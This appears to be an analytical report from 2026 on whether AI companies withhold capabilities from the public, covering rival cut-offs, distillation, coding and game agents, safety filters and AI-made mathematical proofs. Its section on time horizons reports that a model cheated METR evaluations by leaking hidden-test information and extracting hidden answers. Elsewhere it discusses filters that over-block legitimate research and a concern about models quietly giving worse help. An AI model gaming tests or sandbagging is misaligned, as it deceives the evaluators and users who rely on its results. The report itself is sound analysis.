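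OpenAI therefore had a selfish reason to release a model, which is more reassuring than generosity because it doesn't depend on goodwill. But GPT-3 was more than two years old by then. The email is some evidence that companies will release a capability once others are about to, but much less evidence of what they do with one that nobody else is close to having.

A company can also intend to release its models while always having a better one in-house. In the October interview, Altman claimed that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best. Huxiu also reports that OpenAI had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed an internal alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Such safety problems are another reason not to sell a model, though a model that is unsafe to sell may well be unsafe to use internally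 too.

### Cutting off rivals

A company that fears helping its competitors can refuse to sell to them and keep selling to everyone else. OpenAI did this with Cursor, a popular coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several developers, after SpaceX bought it. SpaceX now includes Musk's AI company xAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, noted that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division.

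On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end the contract and proposed doing so on 12 November. Cursor would get no new models in the meantime, so it would miss GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not trust SpaceX to obey its terms. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The violation was distillation, according to the press report that OpenAI cited.

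OpenAI's complaint and its commercial interest would both explain its refusal, so we can't tell from this episode which mattered more. The effect on the public was small either way. Programmers could still use OpenAI's models through Codex or the API. The investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and that its rival Anthropic increased Cursor's supply of Claude on the day of the announcement.

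Even developers of open-weight models have begun to treat large competitors differently. According to Tunguz, the Chinese company Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under a permissive licence on 26 August. Two days later it released its flagship, GLM-5.3, with an extra condition. Companies that host models for others and have more than $10 billion in revenue over any twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. This condition would not affect a game studio or a university.

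Cut-offs probably make a general release more likely, because they let a company avoid some of the harm from selling while keeping most of its customers. A determined rival can still buy access through another firm. Cut-offs could also become more common if AI companies start selling products in many industries, as Kantrowitz expects, because more of their customers would then be competitors. A company that sold its own games might refuse its best model to other studios but still sell it to accountants.

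### Selling a smaller copy

Another compromise is to keep the largest model and sell smaller ones distilled from it. A smaller model needs less computing power for each reply, so the company can serve more customers with the same chips. A rival who tries to distil the smaller model can train only on that model's answers, not on the original's.

The PhD student who predicted this to Field and colleagues thought that the largest model would be uneconomical to sell and that selling it would invite distillation. Altman confirmed in the July podcast that OpenAI distils its own models to make cheaper ones, which he called a very good thing. A company can sell the original at a higher price alongside the distilled version, so this doesn't show that OpenAI keeps the originals from the public. Altman said OpenAI wanted to offer the best choice at every level of quality and cost.

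If a company sold only a smaller copy of its best model, the loss to the public would depend on the task. A small model trained on thousands of examples of software repair might do that job almost as well as the original, and a bank using it to replace a payment system might not notice the difference. The copy might do much worse on a mathematical problem unlike anything in its training examples. Outsiders would struggle to measure the gap in either case because they couldn't run the original for comparison.

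### A limit on building

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. This is different from withholding a model, though the two are easy to confuse. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), AI companies would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if one did not.

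These limits apply to what companies build, while the forecast is about who may use it. If companies did stop at a shared threshold, the slower ones could catch up with the leader. The leader would then have less of an advantage to protect and would lose customers by keeping its model private.

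## Are game development and large software projects being held back?

The public can buy AI models that rebuild old games, rewrite programs of several hundred thousand lines and generate short playable scenes. No AI is known to have made a large original game with little human help, so there is probably no such capability to withhold yet. Restrictions are more likely to affect large software projects, because a model that is good at repairing big programs is also good at finding ways to break into them. Anthropic has also restricted its public model's help with AI research, which often involves large software projects.

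### How large is large?

Games range from card puzzles that one person writes in a weekend to war epics that take hundreds of people years to make, and there is no agreed line between simple and complex ones. A reasonable convention is that a complex game has at least ten hours of original play and would take thirty people two years to make without AI (sixty person-years). A large software project has at least 500,000 lines of code and would take twenty engineers a year without AI (twenty person-years).

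The number of lines is the weakest of these measures, since an AI model can produce a lot of code that nobody needs. Writing code is also only part of either job. A game studio needs art, sound, rules and levels, and somebody has to play the game to decide whether it is fun. A company replacing its payment system has to find out what the old one does, including anything nobody wrote down, and keep paying people during the switch.

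### Two ways to make a game with AI

Agents make games roughly the way studios do. A designer describes the game, and an agent writes the code, usually on top of a game engine, which is ready-made software for graphics, movement and collisions. Other models generate pictures, music and voices, and the agent adds them to the game. It then runs the game, reads the error messages and tries again. The result is an ordinary program, so the studio can edit it, sell copies and rely on it to follow the same rules every time, such as which key opens which door.

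When the player presses a key, a world model generates the next image directly, without a game program. Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that no game engine runs in the background. If the player bumps into a ball on the floor, it should start rolling, even though nobody wrote any code for balls.

This makes a scene very quick to create but hard to keep consistent. A game engine stores the position of every wall, whereas a world model has to generate the wall again each time the player looks at it. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of someone who walks through a castle, turns a corner and comes back to find an extra tower. A filmmaker might accept that, but a game designer can't if players will spend weeks in the same castle.

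### Google's Genie models

Google previewed Genie 3, a world model, in August 2025 and let trusted testers try it. On 29 January 2026 it opened Project Genie, a web app that runs on Genie 3, to adults in the United States who subscribed to its AI Ultra plan. Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) acknowledged in *Project Genie* that a world lasted only 60 seconds, characters could be slow to respond, and the physics was sometimes wrong. The app also lacked some features that Google had shown in August, such as changing the world with a prompt while exploring it. Users could download a video of their visit, but a video is of little use to a developer who wants to sell a game.

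The public got Genie 4 much sooner. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced it in *Genie 4* on 27 October, with sound, better physics and more natural human movement. Scenes stayed consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). Genie 4 could also work with a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which breaks a complicated instruction into steps and adjusts them as the scene changes. At first, only trusted testers could use Genie 4, and everyone else could join a waitlist. *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Tops Benchmarks, But You Can't Use It* (Park, 2026) reported the waitlist alongside the limits on Carbon and warned that the gap between what companies have and what they sell might widen.

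For Genie 4, the gap closed within a month. Google opened the model to eligible Ultra subscribers on 18 November, 22 days after the announcement (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan still had to join a waitlist (らぼまる, *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始*, 2026). Developers got access through the Gemini API on 19 November, with 720p video and sound (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026).

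A games studio could buy access to Genie 4 about three weeks after Google announced it, whereas Genie 3 took nearly six months to reach even American subscribers. There is no sign that a government asked for either delay or used either model in the meantime. Google had ordinary reasons to wait, since it called both models early or experimental, and live video for thousands of players probably needs a lot of computing power.

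A complex game lasts at least ten hours, so it would also need at least three hundred of Genie's two-minute scenes, and what the player did in the first would have to matter in the last. A studio could keep the map, the score and the plot in an ordinary program and use Genie only for the pictures, and perhaps the two methods will merge this way. For now, Genie looks more useful for trying out ideas than for making a complex game.

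### Rebuilding old games

The most impressive public work with agents has been on old games. Companies sell games as machine code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. Decompiling a game means recreating readable source code from that machine code. Hobbyists do this to run a game on a new machine, modify it, find glitches that let them finish it faster, or preserve it. In the strictest version, called matching decompilation, a hobbyist writes source code for one small part of the game, converts it into machine code and compares the result with the original. That part is done when every byte is the same.

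This used to take several active volunteers years for a moderately sized game, according to the administrator of decomp.dev, a website where volunteers shared tools and tracked their progress. On 15 October 2026 the administrator, who goes by Encounter, announced that the site was shutting down because AI had broken the community side of the work. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Encounter explaining that recent frontier models, such as GPT-6 Astra, follow complex directions far better than earlier ones and write more natural code. GPT-6 Astra had been on general sale for six weeks by then. Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* later reported that the site had disabled its public index but would keep its records of existing projects.

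If anything, Encounter complained about too much public access. People with an AI subscription were copying volunteers' half-finished projects and racing to release playable versions first, many of which barely worked. Encounter thought that AI could speed up the work a lot, but only with the right guidance, human input and code reviews.

Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports on a developer's rebuild of the source code of a much bigger game, *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009). So far, 83% of its functions match the original byte for byte. At Gemini 4 Carbon's introductory price, 500 billion input tokens would cost $1 million. TrustList gives a 95% discount for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed, so the cost would fall to about $50,000 if nearly all the tokens were cached. These sums are only a rough guide, because the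 developer may have used another model or a flat-rate subscription. A studio could afford either sum, but few hobbyists could.

Rebuilding a game is easier for AI than inventing one, because the AI can check its work against the original. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* makes this point about a wave of similar projects that includes GoldenEye, Halo, Photoshop and bank mainframes. An agent can try a hundred versions of a function and compare each with the original to find the right one. A new game has no original, so an agent can't use this method to find out whether the last level is boring.

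New games that people make with AI seem to be much smaller. Koebler mentions imitations that take only a few hours to make, and small developers who say that others regularly steal their games this way. Such an imitation may be enough to ruin a small studio, but it takes far less than sixty person-years of work.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measure for software comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks that people have also attempted and rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in about half of its attempts.

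*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a roughly 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

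METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives the results for public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about forty hours, so a model that anyone can buy has already reached the optimistic end of Cotra's forecast.

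A large software project, at twenty person-years, is about 900 working weeks. If the horizon kept doubling at the same pace, in about three years a model could do the whole project as a single task. But engineers can divide the work now. Suppose they split a project into 900 week-long tasks, and an agent succeeds on half of its attempts. If every task has a reliable automatic test, the agent can try again until it passes. The project would take about 1,800 attempts on average, and after up to ten attempts at each task, about one would remain unfinished. Without such tests, a single attempt at each task would leave about 450 faulty pieces, and nobody would know which ones.

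The example simplifies real projects, where an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, and where the pieces have to fit together. But it explains why agents can do so much work when a computer can check the answer and struggle when it can't.

The tests also have to be hard to cheat, or a bank's new payment system could pass every test without working properly. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about a hidden set of tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

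Models are also weak at work that requires judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

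Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's trend is a poor guide to everyday work. For the length of task that models can finish 80% of the time, estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's pace real work would be a year and a half behind the benchmark. Naam thinks the gap is growing. The figures come from two companies whose staff get new models before anyone else. If even they can rarely leave an agent alone with a long and messy task, the public is probably not missing much of that ability yet.

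### Large projects on record

Companies can still use AI for projects far longer than a week, because engineers divide and supervise the work. In 2000, the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting a program from scratch the "single worst strategic mistake" a software company can make. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists several companies that have recently done it, and argues that AI has changed the economics of rewrites.

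GitHub, for example, moved the software that runs its Copilot agents from the programming language TypeScript to Rust. The new version has about 800,000 lines of code, so it is large at least in size. GitHub did the work with Copilot, a coding assistant anyone can subscribe to, although its engineers may have had newer models than its customers did.

Shopify is rewriting its mobile apps, and Discord is replacing the foundations of its desktop and mobile apps. Neither company develops frontier models, so both presumably rely on models they can buy. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, is a less clear case. Its developers moved it from the language Zig to Rust, but Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so the developers could have used new Claude models before the public did.

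Like the rebuilt games, these rewrites are easier to check because a working program already exists to compare them with. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes an Epoch AI benchmark based on this kind of work, in which models have to recreate entire programs without seeing the source code. Similarly, in October Koebler saw mostly functional copies of Adobe's and Microsoft's office and design software that people had made with AI. The originals cost hundreds of dollars a year. Designing a product that nobody has made before is harder to check and probably harder to automate.

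Customers can also choose between several strong models for this work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164 on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that covers only software engineering. If Anthropic had stopped selling Fable 5.1 at that point, its customers could have switched to a model three points behind.

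### Why a cyber gate catches ordinary coding

To fix a bug in a large program, a programmer starts from a symptom, such as a wrong total on an invoice, and traces the data back through many files to the code that relies on a false assumption. Someone looking for security flaws searches for the same kind of mistake and then works out whether an outsider could exploit it. An AI model that gets better at tracing bugs through a large codebase will therefore tend to get better at finding security flaws too. METR saw a small example of this when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by finding holes in the software that was testing it.

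According to TrustList, Google designed Gemini 4 Carbon for long engineering jobs, such as finding the cause of subtle bugs across large codebases and patching them. Google also designed it for cyber defence, which means finding vulnerabilities, checking whether attackers could exploit them and writing the fix. The two kinds of work are nearly the same, apart from the check on exploitation.

Google gave Carbon to cyber defenders first, so ordinary programmers waited thirteen days for a tool Google had built partly for them. They didn't lose much, because Argon was already on sale, and Park notes that Ars Technica called Carbon only a slightly improved version of it. The same restriction on a model with a big lead over its competitors would hurt programmers much more, even if nobody meant to restrict programming.

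Filters can also cause trouble because they have to infer the user's purpose from the text. Suppose a programmer asks a model to list every place where a program fails to check its input. The request looks the same whether the programmer plans to repair the program or attack it, so a stricter filter will stop more attacks but also block more repairs.

Mistaken blocks do more damage to long projects than to short conversations. If a filter stops one harmless step in a thousand, a ten-step conversation has a 99% chance of finishing without interruption. An agent working through a 10,000-step project would be interrupted about ten times on average, and its chance of finishing without interruption is less than one in 20,000. An engineer who is watching can rephrase the request and carry on, but an agent working overnight may stop. A filter that most customers never notice could therefore make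 a large unattended project impractical.

Verified access solves part of this problem for security firms and large banks. It does much less for an independent programmer rewriting an old accounting program, who has no security team and may not see the job as security work.

### Fable 5's limits on AI research

Anthropic also gave Fable 5 filters that block some help with AI research. This research often requires a large software project, because training a model takes code that prepares huge amounts of data and coordinates thousands of chips. At least one user thought the filters had more to do with competition than with safety.

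Users' accounts from the summer of 2026 differ on how much harmless work the filters blocked. One user said that Fable refused anything involving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, even for toy models. The same user asked it to do some routine code cleanup and consider an unusual design for a small model. Fable refused, and refused again after the user removed the most suspicious phrase. Something earlier in the long conversation may have triggered the filter.

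Other complaints came from people who weren't training models. A researcher who used Fable to review documents and think through strategy was blocked fairly often over about five days, and suspected the biology filter in some cases. Another researcher, who works on ways to control AI models that might not be trustworthy, said that cyber filters had already been a huge problem with an earlier Claude model and that Fable refused a broader range of work.

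But another user worked on several small language models for about two million tokens without trouble, while taking care to phrase requests neutrally. Someone else tried to set off the AI research filter on purpose and was blocked only when Fable's answer turned to networks that imitate nerve cells, which suggests that the biology filter was responsible. The same subject caused no block in Claude Code. These are anecdotes from a handful of people, so they can't show how often the filters made mistakes.

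The user who complained about pretraining also worried that Fable might quietly give worse help instead of refusing. That would be harder to deal with than a block, because the customer wouldn't know to switch to another model. The user stopped using Fable for such work for a while, but later thought it was probably safe to try again. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and the filters may well behave differently now.

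Security researchers could apply to have the cyber filters relaxed, but users discussing the problem knew of no similar scheme for AI research. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, did not have a version of Fable without the AI research filters at the time. OpenAI, by contrast, had given METR what METR called a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently one without the usual safeguards.

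The restriction on AI research is the closest thing in software to what many researchers predicted in 2025. Anthropic's staff presumably have a model that helps them train its successor, while the public version may refuse to help outsiders with similar work. But there is no evidence that a government uses this ability, and outsiders can try a competitor's model.

### What would a government gain?

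A government would gain almost nothing by keeping AI game development tools to itself. Games earn money when the public buys them. An army could use the same tools to build training simulations, but those simulations would work just as well if studios used the tools to make games. A ban would also hurt the country's own studios, which compete with studios abroad. If the public loses this capability, the loss will most likely be a side effect of restricting a general model for some other reason.

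Governments have more to gain from using AI on large software projects than on game development, but exclusive access would add little for most of these projects. A tax agency may even be better off if the model is public, because governments buy much of their software from contractors, who could then use it too.

Exclusive use matters more in defence and intelligence. An army wants its weapons software to improve faster than its enemy's, and an intelligence agency wants to know about flaws that nobody else has found or fixed. A private model would give them this advantage only until another country or company had one as good, and open-weight models follow some months behind. Meanwhile, the country's own hospitals and banks would keep running old code full of flaws that the model could have fixed.

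Software for AI research is the most likely exception. A government that shared the researchers' worry about a runaway lead would have a strong reason to restrict access to a model that could automate this research, even if companies lost sales. It could ask companies to put stricter versions of Fable's research filters on their public models and give only approved laboratories the unfiltered ones. The public could still use the filtered models for other software work, such as rewriting payment systems and rebuilding old games.

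## Is AI for scientific discovery being held back?

The public can buy AI models that solve open problems in mathematics, but AI companies made most of the best-known discoveries of 2026 with stronger models that they had not released. They published the proofs, so any mathematician could use the results immediately. In biology, filters and vetting keep some abilities from most scientists even when the model is on sale. No government is known to have made a major discovery with a model that the public could not use.

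A company can withhold the model, the computing power to run it at scale, or the discovery itself, and it may withhold one without the others. A chemist might be able to buy a model but not run ten thousand copies of it, or might read about a new catalyst without access to the model that designed it.

Mathematics offers the best evidence because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. To have a proof checked, mathematicians write it in Lean, a programming language that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones.

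### How OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

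According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began training a new internal model, "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", on 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the new model to work on all the open ones. They divided its agents into groups and gave each group a version of a problem. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, while others tried to disprove it. The agents in a group could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

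Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem in about 50 hours. It concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction). OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to start from. Staff also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

A group of about 10,000 agents found the answer on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. They described a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti. It spins faster without limit, although its energy stays finite and the outside force acting on it stays smooth. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. The public could already buy GPT-6 Astra, but not the model that found the proof, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize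 Problems* also reported.

### What would the same run cost a customer?

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would total 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of non-stop work by one agent. This is an upper limit, because many of the agents joined partway through.

The token count is a better guide to the cost. The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems. Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million. OpenAI hasn't published a price for the internal model, so the table uses three assumptions.

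| Assumed price per million output tokens | Navier–Stokes alone | All the problems |
|---|---|---|
| $10, the introductory price of Gemini 4 Carbon | $1.3 million | $3 million |
| $50, the price of GPT-6 Astra | $6.5 million | $15 million |
| $100, a guess for a stronger model | $13 million | $30 million |

The middle row fits Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), which reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The table leaves out input tokens, which could add a lot to the cost because the agents spent much of their time reading each other's messages. The last column is probably closer to what a customer would need, since nobody knew in advance which problem the agents would solve.

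Even if OpenAI had put the model on general sale that week, hardly any mathematician could have repeated the $6.5 million run. A customer would also have needed a rate limit high enough for the agents' average output of about 25 million tokens a minute. A large drug company or an intelligence agency could pay that much, but most university departments could not. A high price can therefore keep most people from using a capability without any ban, at least until the price falls.

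Most mathematical research costs far less. If the Euler agents wrote as fast as the Navier–Stokes agents, their solution would have cost roughly $37,000 at Astra's price. Anthropic used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took about six billion output tokens. At the same price, those tokens would cost $300,000, which a large grant could cover.

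OpenAI's biggest release of results cost even less per problem. On 6 October it published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so if failures cost as much as successes, each result cost $1,100 to $11,000 including failed attempts. At that rate, a mathematician with a modest grant could try a few dozen problems and expect to make progress on several.

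### Which models made the discoveries?

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that any smooth space that is topologically the same as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same as it. Two spaces are topologically the same if one can be continuously deformed into the other and back, and smoothly the same if this can be done without creating any sharp corners or sudden changes of direction.

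An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December. A mathematician can't test every possible smooth match between two spaces, so the model used invariants, quantities that must agree whenever two spaces are smoothly the same. It built a sphere whose invariant differs from the ordinary sphere's. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one such sphere, which is enough to settle the conjecture. The papers construct infinitely many.

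Google DeepMind used an internal version of Gemini 4 to work on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. The predictions concern class groups, which measure how badly unique factorisation fails in number systems larger than the whole numbers. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided Cogentic, a multi-agent system, to a proof that one part of these groups has an average size of exactly 2, as predicted. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), DeepMind posted two papers on 2 December and promised to add the Lean code soon.

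*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Some months earlier, Anthropic had asked Claude to try the same problem. Claude failed, but in the process it found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. OpenAI's October papers had also settled part of the question by showing that the function has no zeros in a quarter of the region where they might lie.

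Publicly sold models have solved famous problems too. On 19 July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when systems of polynomial equations can be reversed, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, also solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. Willison reports that they worked on it for almost a year with Claude and Codex, mainly using GPT-5.6 Sol, and had their breakthrough on 15 August. The rumour that OpenAI's staff heard was about this work.

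The table lists the main results of 2026 and the models behind them.

| Date | Result | Model | On sale at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Internal OpenAI model | No |
| July | Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture | Claude Fable 5 | Yes |
| Summer | Ten open problems | Internal version of GPT-6 Astra | No, but soon afterwards |
| August | Euler equations with an outside force | Claude and Codex, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol | Mostly |
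| September | Navier–Stokes, and Euler without a force | Internal OpenAI model | No |
| October | Results on 372 open problems | OpenAI model, probably internal | Probably not |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Internal Claude models | No |
| December | One case of Cohen–Lenstra | Internal version of Gemini 4 | No |
| December | Disproof of the smooth 4D Poincaré conjecture | Internal OpenAI model | No |

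Two of the nine entries came from models on sale, and Alpöge, who works for an AI company, took part in both. Six, and probably seven, came from unreleased models. For much of 2026, then, AI companies' staff clearly had better tools than everyone else for the hardest problems in mathematics.

The table exaggerates the gap, though, because it mostly lists what companies chose to announce. A company has good reason to try its newest model on a famous problem and tell the press, while a professor who solves a minor problem with a subscription gets much less attention. Anderson's *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026) describes how easy this has become. A mathematician can paste an open problem into Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra, add some encouragement and come back an hour or two later. It is hard to know how much such work adds up to. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR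 judged that AI had probably sped up mathematical discovery, but that the speed-up was hard to measure.

Some of the gaps were also short. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced its result on the unit distance problem, Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the model was trained for general reasoning, so it was not a specialist mathematics tool that OpenAI might have kept for itself. The ten summer results came from a version of Astra that customers could buy in September. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices.

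The internal model that solved Navier–Stokes is a harder case because, if no public model could do the same by 5 December, the public had lacked that capability for three months. But only OpenAI's staff are known to have used the model, so this gap supports what many AI researchers predicted about companies and doesn't show that governments had anything better.

### What the public gets from a published proof

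Within a day of the Poincaré result, Kim Morrison, a mathematician outside OpenAI, had started to build on it. One of OpenAI's two proofs uses "lasagna modules", a tool that Morrison had helped to invent. That proof had no Lean version yet, so Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, posted a plan for writing one and invited readers to work on it with their own AI models. Outsiders could therefore use the discovery, although the model that made it was not public.

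Publication can still be incomplete. OpenAI gave the prompts for only ten of its October results, and Leech and colleagues complain that the "reasoning traces" for those ten are only compressed summaries of the model's attempts. Outsiders can read the other proofs but can't learn much from them about how to get a model to find new ones. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as millions of lines of Lean code. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages and that there was no ordinary paper at first. A computer can check a proof of that length, but mathematicians may need years to learn from it.

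These results had little commercial or military value, so there was little reason to keep them secret. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though in *The Mathocalypse* he expected some to become useful once people understood the ideas. A company gains prestige by publishing a proof about exotic spheres and loses almost nothing. It might be much less willing to publish a new battery material or a way to read encrypted messages.

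### A discovery that may be secret

A possible case of the last kind arose in December 2026. On 2 December the NSA urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Nine companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google and OpenAI, supported the move in a joint statement. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects websites, wrote: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He added that the companies could not yet give all the details, according to Robinson (2026), *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption*.

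Radar Digital's *Cloudflare CEO warns of AI threat to encryption* (2026) reported that the companies had received confidential information about discoveries in cryptography. Prince told people to assume the discoveries affected any system using RSA or elliptic curves, the two methods that protect most internet traffic. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell by as much as 14%. Nolan's *‘This isn’t over’* (2026) reported that Prince had said in an interview the day before the NSA's warning that AI was on course to break some of the mathematics that keeps the internet secure.

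Nobody outside the briefing can tell how serious the discovery is. *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026) reports that cryptographers said the danger might be overstated. Prince also had something to gain, because Cloudflare sells security and its shares rose 15% the next day. Days earlier, an Anthropic paper on attacks against several post-quantum methods had caused a similar panic, until readers noticed that the attacks would be impossible in practice. Landymore (2026) describes both episodes in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet”*.

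If the discovery is real, a few officials and companies know something valuable that the public doesn't. They have a good reason to keep it secret, because publishing a working attack before banks have changed their encryption would help thieves. An intelligence agency could meanwhile use the attack to read other countries' messages, though there is no public evidence that the NSA has done so. The NSA has warned potential targets to protect themselves, which would be odd if it mainly wanted to spy on them. The secrecy also covers only one result, so we can't infer from it whether the public can buy a model capable of finding that result.

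### Biology and chemistry

Biologists face tighter restrictions than mathematicians because the answers to some of their ordinary questions are also useful for making weapons. A vaccine researcher needs to know which mutations would let a virus escape the immune system, and so does someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. Chemists have the same problem with pesticides, some of which are closely related to nerve agents.

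Even a very accurate filter will mostly block harmless requests. Suppose one in 100,000 questions about biology is dangerous, and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It will then block about a thousand legitimate requests for every dangerous one. The developer could relax the filter, but may well prefer to keep blocking legitimate requests because a single missed one might help someone start an epidemic.

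OpenAI has responded by vetting users. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for work such as drug discovery, genomics and protein design, which GovAI counts as a trusted-access release. OpenAI started with business customers in the United States and looked for legitimate research with a public benefit, proper oversight to prevent misuse, and secure systems restricted to approved staff. Accepted organisations can use the model to review literature, suggest hypotheses, plan experiments and work with scientific databases. Anthropic similarly offers vetted biomedical researchers Mythos 5.2, which has fewer blocks than Fable 5.2.

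Such rules favour large institutions. A drug company already has lawyers, security staff and a safety committee, so it can provide the evidence OpenAI wants. A three-person start-up or a university laboratory in Kenya may be just as trustworthy but find it much harder to prove.

How much these scientists lose depends on their field. Someone who studies how plants respond to drought can probably do nearly everything with a public model, but the filters may block the central question of a project on how bird flu spreads between mammals. A government laboratory that works on defence against biological weapons could get a model without those filters, which is perhaps the most plausible way for a government to have a scientific capability that the public is denied. The capability would be fairly narrow, though, and vetted companies and universities might have it too.

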